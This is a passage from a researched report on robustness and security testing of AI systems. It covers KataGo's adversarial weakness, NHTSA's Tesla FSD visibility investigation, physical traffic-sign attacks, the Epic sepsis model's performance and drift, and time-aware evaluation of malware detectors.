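An AI security test under prEN 18282 might miss the weakness too. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change, but the ring attack is a whole game of well-formed moves, with no original input to change. The closest match in the draft standards is ISO/IEC's reachability tests for robustness, which run whole sequences of actions, but a random selection of games would almost never include a ring.

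A red team with the goal "make KataGo lose" would have a better chance, but it would still need to change how it checks repairs. Security testers usually close a finding by repeating the original attack after the repair. KataGo passed that check in May 2023, when the old opponent won none of its 50 games. To learn whether the repair worked, the testers would have had to train a new opponent against the repaired program.

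## Driver assistance: poor visibility and altered road signs

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. If it relies on cameras, it can fail in the same two ways as an image classifier. Glare or fog can hide the road, and someone can alter a sign so that the software misreads it but drivers don't. ImageNet-C simulates bad weather in single photographs, but a car takes many pictures of the same sign as it approaches and can warn the driver when its camera images are poor. Testing the model alone doesn't show how much the repeated pictures or the warning help.

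### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

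NHTSA closed this preliminary stage on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for review.

The alleged defect also became more specific, from a failure in 2024 to "react appropriately" to poor visibility to a failure in 2026 to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the system hands over to the driver in time, which is a form of what ISO/IEC call robustness through organisation.

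Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and added a program to detect degraded cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the program either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is of little use, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react at 65 mph (29 metres a second) travels about 44 metres before touching the brake.

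Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

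Nobody knows how often such crashes happen. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### What the regulator wants to know about degraded cameras

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, made 24 requests to Tesla, several of which amount to a robustness test plan. Tesla has to list the conditions in which FSD recognises poor visibility and keeps driving, those in which it recognises poor visibility and hands over control, and those it can't recognise. For the handovers, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to disengage. It also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in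 clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

NHTSA has also asked for counts of correct and false detections, and for any trade-offs that Tesla observed when it reduced unnecessary braking. False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. In an invented example, visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the detector raises an alert in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts, and the manufacturer would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

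Tesla must also explain a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and supply everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA also asks whether 15 public claims about FSD are accurate. One is Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The claim is relevant to safety because a driver who believes it has less reason to watch the road in fog.

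The letter requests total mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. That isn't enough to work out how many crashes FSD has per mile driven in fog, or whether human drivers crash less often there.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but in a memo of 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false braking to 23 September. The extension is the latest step in the public file, which contains no finding yet on whether the system is defective. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the trade news site Electrek, describes an engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall.

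### From laboratory signs to four cars on a roof

Research on altered signs began with models in laboratories. In 2017 and 2018, researchers showed that printed posters and stickers could stop image-recognition models from detecting a stop sign, and the technology site CNET reported that it was "surprisingly easy to bamboozle a self-driving car". *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The paper presented this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

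Results from one car are weak evidence about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; a different Wang from the one who studied Go) tested four recent car models from leading brands, which they did not name. They focused on attacks meant to hide a sign from the car. They reproduced three published attacks, designing each on two publicly available AI models without any knowledge of the cars' software. Their versions worked about as well as the originals or better on the laboratory models, so poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

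The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the cars moving at 5 mph. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with six altered versions of the sign and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. In all five pairs, the car recognised the unaltered sign every time.

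| Car and sign | Car remembers a sign after it disappears | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 18 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 6 of 18 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attackers tried their patterns on unfamiliar models. Two of the altered stop signs still worked on Car 2 in all three runs, including one from an attack that had succeeded only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in every run, although its inventors had used it successfully on a commercial car.

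With only three runs per combination, a pattern that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three in about one case in 20. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, because the car has several chances to read the sign on each approach and all three runs of each combination ended the same way. That is plausible, but the tests can't rule out attacks that work occasionally.

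### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored the signs they detected. To check, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position, whereas object tracking typically keeps one for at most three seconds.

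To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car needs only one good look. A fake sign, on the other hand, has to fool the car only once. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and remember a sign. If $f_i$ is the chance that a hiding attack works in stretch $i$, and $g_i$ the chance that a fake sign does, then

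$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m}f_i,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-g_i).$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the fake sign 96.9%. A test that averaged over single pictures would score both attacks at 50%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to rates they had measured on laboratory models. One attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of pictures on average, working almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of pictures between 5 and 10 metres. Once they allowed for memory, its success rate fell to 6.6%. In another team's pair of attacks, the attacker had a copy of the model. The hiding attack did better than the fake sign on single pictures, but with memory the fake sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%.

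But memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. Car 1 had no such memory, yet no attack worked on it, and the only car that missed altered signs did have one. The formula also assumes that an attack's success in one stretch is independent of its success in the others. If a pattern that works in one stretch tends to work in the next, hiding attacks will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

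The low speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, and at 35 mph it takes 3.2 seconds. If a car needs one second to recognise a sign and an attack works 90% of the time in each second, then by the formula, the attack has a 10% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 73% chance at 35 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore be too low for ordinary roads.

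### Testing the model, the sign reader and the car

A model that recognises a sign in only half of foggy images could still serve a driver well if the car's system stores the sign after recognising it once. But the system may also store a false detection, such as a shadow that the model briefly mistakes for a speed-limit sign. The model's score on individual images is therefore not enough to show how well the whole system works.

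Even the rooftop test checked only what appeared on the dashboard, not whether the car or the driver slowed down. It counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the stop symbol appeared at any time before the car passed the sign. At 35 mph, a driver who first sees the symbol 7 metres from the sign has less than half a second to react. The sign reader would pass the test, but the car would still cross the junction without stopping. As with Tesla's alerts, a useful test has to measure when the driver gets the information.

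A test of the whole car should also include other sources of information. Some systems can take speed limits from a digital map, which could correct a misreading. The rooftop signs weren't on any map, so the experiment couldn't measure this benefit. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested used maps for sign recognition.

### One misread sign under four sets of rules

Carmakers follow separate rules for attacks, natural hazards and the driver's role. Suppose a car sold in Europe fails to detect a 30 km/h sign outside a school and continues at 50 km/h. The cause might be low sun behind the sign, a pattern that someone designed to fool the camera, or a concert sticker that a teenager put on the sign with no intent to affect cars.

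UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved under it, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks from development until after the sale. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each type, test its protections and watch for new attacks. The regulation's list of threats deals mainly with servers, communications, software updates and the vehicle's connections. It mentions interference with sensors only briefly, but manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that aren't on the list. The designed pattern would come up in this process if someone on the security team thought of it.

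The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 offers a method for that assessment. The team identifies what needs protection, here the correct reading of the speed limit. It then describes the threat, rates the harm and the feasibility of the attack, and decides whether to reduce or accept the risk. A team might cite the 6.67% to argue that sign attacks are hardly feasible. That argument would be badly wrong about stop signs if the team's product were Car 2, so the team ought to test its own car.

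ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction or an attack. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun behind a sign, that expose a weakness in the design. They then test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. This process should identify the low sun and, if the engineers consider partly covered signs, the concert sticker. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the designed pattern is the security team's responsibility.

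UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and warn the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what it can do. The regulation makes the driver the last safeguard against a misread sign, whether the error comes from poor visibility or from an altered sign.

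| Rules | Low sun | Designed pattern | Concert sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Yes, if the manufacturer lists the threat | Probably not |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | No | Yes, if engineers consider covered signs |
| UN Regulation 171 | Through a warning or the driver | Through the driver | Through the driver |

The designed pattern is the case most likely to be left out of these processes. A safety engineer can exclude it because it is an attack, and a security engineer can exclude it because nobody has touched the car. The warning system may also miss it, because a detector can learn to notice glare, which degrades the whole image, but an altered sign can leave the image sharp.

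Separate tests can also miss combinations of conditions. A pattern might cause errors only in low sun, but the safety team would test low sun with clean signs and the security team might test patterns at midday. One team's repair can also undo the other's work. Making the sign reader less sensitive can stop it from reporting signs that aren't there, but it also makes real signs easier to hide. Wang and colleagues suggest that an effort to reduce false alarms may be one reason Car 2 was so vulnerable, though they couldn't inspect its software. Both teams would need to repeat their tests after any such change.

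None of these rules governs the Tesla investigation. The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own cars, so NHTSA mostly looks for defects after the cars are on the road. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will start applying to other products in August 2028, but it won't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law.

### Whether anyone would attack a road sign

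It can be argued that time spent on sign attacks would be better spent on fog. Researchers carried out all the sign attacks described here, while NHTSA's nine crashes happened on public roads without any attacker. Someone who wants to cause an accident can also simply remove a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and misleads human drivers too. Attackers have little to gain from patterns that work on one model of car and fail on another.

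That is a good argument for testing fog first and more thoroughly, but a weaker one for not testing altered signs at all. Drivers soon report a missing stop sign, but they might ignore a sticker that affects only one model of car, and the car's records would show an ordinary missed sign. Few cases are known partly because nobody is looking for them, and if Tesla has trouble finding its own crashes in its data, a manufacturer could easily overlook a few sign attacks.

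Fake signs deserve more attention than hidden ones because a car that stores the signs it detects needs to detect a fake only once to be fooled. Pranksters also have more reason to use fake signs, which could make passing cars brake or display the wrong speed limit.

The basic test is also quick. Once they had made the 14 signs, Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test each sign three times. The manufacturer of Car 2 could have found out in an afternoon that its car missed two altered stop signs every time. Passing the test would cover only the patterns tested, just as KataGo's defence against one ring attack didn't protect it from the next.

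## Hospital sepsis prediction: failure without an attacker

People altered the road signs to fool a car, but the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, performed badly without an attacker. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so a program that detected sepsis before doctors did would be very valuable.

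Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. These facts include whether the patient is receiving antibiotics. The model updates the score about every 15 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

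### Two in three cases missed

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Afterwards they used the records to establish which patients had developed sepsis. Their published totals imply these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
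|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, was 33% (843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases set off an alert). Positive predictive value, or precision, was 12% (843 of the 6,971 alerts were right). Negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis, was 95%. But 93% of all stays were free of sepsis anyway, so a doctor learned very little from the absence of an alert.

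These figures depend on the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks patients, whatever the threshold. If $S_+$ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and $S_-$ that of one without, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_+>S_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_+=S_-).$$

The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022).

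Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

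The timing of the predictions also matters. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital from October 2018 to December 2020 and varied only which of the model's predictions were counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
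| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses these orders is therefore relying on suspicions clinicians already have. Without that help, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Part of the drop may be because the model has less information about a patient early in a stay.

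### More alerts for fewer patients

COVID-19 reached US hospitals a few months after the first validation period ended. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. It compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

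The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but cancellations alone can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or whose records looked more like sepsis.

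At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever was a fairly good reason to suspect a bacterial infection, but now many feverish patients had a virus. One of the letter's signatories chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

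It is less clear that the model's accuracy fell. The 24-hospital study didn't measure accuracy, and the letter gives no figures. Kamran's AUC of 0.62, from a period that includes about the first nine months of the pandemic, is almost the same as the pre-pandemic 0.63. However, a temporary drop could easily go unnoticed in an average over more than two years.

The AUC could also have stayed the same while the number of alerts became unmanageable. If a pandemic added three points to every patient's score, the ranking of patients would not change, but everyone who used to score between 3 and 6 would now set off an alert. The model would be robust in its AUC but not in its number of alerts, which mattered more to the nurses.

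### Which failures were robustness failures

Robustness concerns how far performance falls from a known baseline, so weak performance from the start is not a robustness failure. At Michigan, the first measured baseline was already poor.

Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's may come from distribution shift, since Epic developed the model at other hospitals. A 2023 study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the shift, because Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Kamran's results show that the choice of which predictions to count can change the AUC by 0.40 at a single hospital.

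The pandemic is a much clearer case of a changed patient population. It also changed clinical practice, because the hospitals chose to postpone operations. Practice can also change less visibly. Finlayson and colleagues mention new sets of standard orders, which can strongly affect a model's output, and payment rules that led hospitals to record more sepsis diagnoses. Because the first version of Epic's model treats antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, a hospital that started giving them more often as a precaution would probably get more alerts, even if its patients were no sicker.

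Each cause calls for a different check. The following ones are mostly adapted from Finlayson and colleagues' recommendations.

| Cause | How a hospital could find it |
|---|---|
| Weak from the start | Run the model silently on local patients and compare its scores with later diagnoses |
| Changed patient population | Track the mix of patients and the share with an alert |
| Changed clinical practice | Measure accuracy again after new treatments or ordering rules |
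| Changed record software | Compare the model's inputs and scores before and after each update |

A penetration test would not have revealed these problems. If Michigan had hired testers in 2019 and they had found no way to read patient records, alter scores or shut down the alerts, the model would still have missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. It missed them even though the records were genuine and the software calculated the formula correctly. The testers also couldn't have judged the alerts without knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis, and penetration testers have no reason to collect diagnoses.

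### What a simple alarm would have noticed

In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first COVID case, the share of patients in the 24 hospitals who had an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A week later it was 10.6%, but the number of alerts was still normal, at 911 a day, because there were fewer patients. An alarm based on the share would have gone off a week earlier than one based on the number, and about two weeks before alerts reached the 43% increase. A single hospital has fewer patients and more random variation, so its alarm would have to be less sensitive.

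Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the alerts are wrong. If the new patients do have sepsis, the hospital wants the extra alerts. Staff have to check diagnoses to find out, which takes longer. Nurses noticed the problem at Michigan, and Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make it easy for staff to report such concerns to a committee that can switch a model off.

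More elaborate methods compare the full pattern of incoming data with the original data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study using 186,266 retinal photographs, concludes that effective tools exist for detecting shifts that matter to patients. The researchers recommend testing these tools on real past shifts before manufacturers rely on them. They also warn that an outside auditor may not know the product well enough.

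### The second version is better but uneven

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, the study set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases analysed.

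| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new one in every system. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Epic seems to have fixed the worst weakness that Kamran and colleagues found.

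The last column shows a remaining gap. The new model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these were 30.1% of all cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, which is only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The thresholds are just as important for robustness. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The model did best where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse in large specialist hospitals, where sepsis more often develops during a long stay. False alarms remain common everywhere, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

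These tests began as soon as each health system introduced the second version and covered between two and 17 months, so they give little evidence about how well it performs under gradual change. They also don't show how well it works without local adjustment, or whether it saves lives. As of August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Michigan had gone back to the first version after the 2020 switch-off and used it for alerts until it introduced the second in late 2024.

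### Two tracks at the US regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and treats security and AI performance on separate tracks.

The security track is backed by Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must plan how to find and handle vulnerabilities after the sale, provide patches and supply an inventory of all software components. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* notes that failure to comply is a prohibited act.

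The FDA's guidance recommends ways to meet these duties, including threat models and security testing. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, makes only minor changes, mainly to match new quality management rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The FDA assesses the plan for post-sale security before it clears the device, according to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance Summary 2026*.

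The performance track is less settled. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices over their whole life cycle. It encourages manufacturers to test performance across patient groups and to monitor it for drift after the sale (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

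Guidance on planned changes is already final. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future model updates and the tests for them. It can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining as long as sensitivity on recent patients doesn't fall.

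| | Cybersecurity | AI performance over time |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Legal duties under Section 524B, plus recommendations | Mostly recommendations |
| After the sale | Watch for vulnerabilities and issue patches | Watch for drift and make planned updates |
| Guidance in late 2026 | Final since 3 February 2026 | Life cycle: draft since January 2025. Planned changes: final since August 2025 |

Manufacturers of cyber devices must by law supply a software inventory, but checking for drift is only a draft recommendation. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has also lacked a central way to follow the more than 1,600 AI devices it has authorised, and that there is a new contract to build one.

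### Whether sepsis tools are covered

The FDA appears to consider software like Epic's model a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) includes, among its examples of devices, software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff. The law exempts some decision-support programs if, among other requirements, doctors can review the reasons for the advice themselves. The FDA doesn't think doctors have time to do this when an alarm concerns a life-threatening condition. But the guidance is not binding and doesn't name Epic's product.

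Hospitals adopted Epic's model long before the FDA had cleared any tool of this kind. On 30 April 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis program from the company Bayesian Health. The company's announcement, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, published by Health IT Outcomes, describes the program as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. If so, Epic's model had no such clearance by then.

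Section 524B requires manufacturers to show that they meet its security requirements when they apply to the FDA to market a cyber device. If a company treats its software as exempt and never applies, the FDA doesn't review the software's threat model or accuracy, and hospitals have to review both themselves.

### When a patch changes the predictions

Software updates matter to both cybersecurity and robustness testing. Finlayson and colleagues warn that even a routine update to a record system can change how it defines a variable and break a model's predictions. Suppose a security patch replaces a database component, and temperatures now reach the model in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. The model then treats a fever of 38.5 °C (101.3 °F) as 38.5 °F, a dangerously low temperature, and loses one of its main clues. A penetration test would confirm that the patch closed the security hole, but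 some patients with sepsis would no longer set off an alert.

A hospital can detect whether a security patch has changed the system's scores by running 1,000 stored records through it before and after the patch. A patch that only fixes security shouldn't change any scores, so the test is quick and needs no diagnoses. If the vulnerability is serious, it may be safest to install the patch at once and switch the alerts off until the scores match.

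That test doesn't work for retraining, which is meant to change the scores. The hospital needs data from recent patients with known diagnoses, and probably a new threshold. Retraining also exposes the model to data poisoning through the hospital's old records.

Corrupted data can also look like drift. If a faulty connection or an intruder added two degrees to every temperature on its way into the record, alerts would rise much as they did in April 2020. The hospital's AI committee might suspect a new infection while its security team saw nothing unusual in the model's behaviour. Before anyone retrains the model, the teams should compare a few stored temperatures with the thermometer readings, which would reveal the error, and check the access logs, which might show whether someone had tampered with the data. Retraining makes sense when the patients have really changed, but retraining on corrupted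 temperatures would teach the model to treat a high fever as normal, and it would then miss real fevers once someone repaired the connection.

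## Malware detection: when attackers cause the change

Malware writers want their harmful software, such as viruses and ransomware, to fool detectors, whereas nobody changed the data behind Epic's sepsis model to fool it. But malware writers also release new programs for other reasons. When a detector performs worse than it did last year, its maker often can't tell whether it has a robustness problem, a security problem or both.

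### How a learned detector works and why its data age

Older antivirus programs compare each file with patterns taken from known malware. A learned detector can also recognise new malware. It turns each file into a list of numbers, called features, such as the file's size or the number of warnings produced when a program tries to read its structure. A model trained on files known to be harmful or harmless turns these features into a score, and the detector blocks files that score above a threshold. The detector's maker sets the threshold so that it blocks few harmless files, often 1% or less.

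Companies need such automation because people can't check everything. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 files by hand.

Training data becomes outdated because both harmful and harmless software change. New malware often belongs to a new family, meaning a group of closely related malicious programs, and its features may be unlike anything in the training data. This is covariate shift. The link between a feature and malware can also change. If few legitimate developers compress their programs, compression is a good sign of malware, but once many do, a compressed program is more likely than before to be harmless. This is concept drift in the strict sense, although malware researchers tend to use the term for any change over time.

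Malware families come and go quickly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used nine months of Windows malware from 2024, and 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

### Tests that let the detector see the future

For years, published scores suggested that ageing hardly mattered. Some Android malware detectors had an F1 score of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines precision $p$ and recall $r$, and a perfect detector scores 1:

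$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues showed in *TESSERACT* (2018) that flawed tests had inflated many of these scores, including some of their own. Researchers usually shuffled all the files, trained a detector on nine tenths and tested it on the rest. The detector could therefore be tested on malware from 2014 after training on close relatives from 2016, which is impossible in real use.

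They retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. In the time-ordered test, the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and classified apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives F1 scores for tests in which malware made up the same share of the training and test data.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
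| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Past and future mixed, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

About 10% of Android apps are malware, so the time-ordered test with 10% malware is the realistic one. With 90% malware, the score barely shows the effect of ageing. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps with 10% malware, it gives 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.77. With 90% malware, it gives 810 correct alerts and 5 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.94.

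Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. The harmful and harmless files must also come from the same period, because otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones. To summarise the decay, they average the score over time. If $s_k$ is the score in month $k$ and $N$ the number of months, the "area under time" is

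$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{s_k+s_{k+1}}{2}.$$

In the time-ordered test, DREBIN's average recall over two years was only 0.48, so it missed about half the malware. The test also changed the ranking of the three detectors. MaMaDroid had the best published score but did worst in this test, while a neural network did best with a score of 0.64.

Retraining raised DREBIN's average score from 0.58 to 0.71 when experts labelled the 1% of apps it classified with the least confidence each month. That came to 709 apps in all, or about 30 a month, which is less than a day's work for a company that can review 80 a day. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised the score to 0.82, still below the 0.91 of the shuffled test.

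### What can still go wrong in a time-ordered test

Training a detector on older data and testing it on newer data doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) describes "temporal luck", in which the choice of years decides the result. On one dataset, the MalScan detector scored 0.42 in the year after training when it was trained on data from 2015, and 0.83 when it was trained on data from 2017.

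The source of the files matters even more. DREBIN scored 0.90 when the harmless apps came from one group of app stores and the malware from another. When the researchers swapped the sources for the test, its score fell to 0.08, apparently because it had learned to recognise the stores.

Establishing an app's date is also difficult. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date stored inside each app. For about 25,000 apps, they had compared it with the date the app was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. But Chow and colleagues point out that attackers can easily change the internal dates, and that old malware often reappears years later. They recommend using the date when an app entered the app store.

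*Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) found clearly unreliable creation dates in 45% of the malicious Windows programs in its training data and 24% of the harmless ones. Ordinary development tools can produce such dates, so a false date doesn't prove an intent to deceive. None of the models Raff and Kapoor trained could put the programs in a useful time order, so researchers still need to know when each program was first seen.

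### Evasive files are harder to detect than new ones

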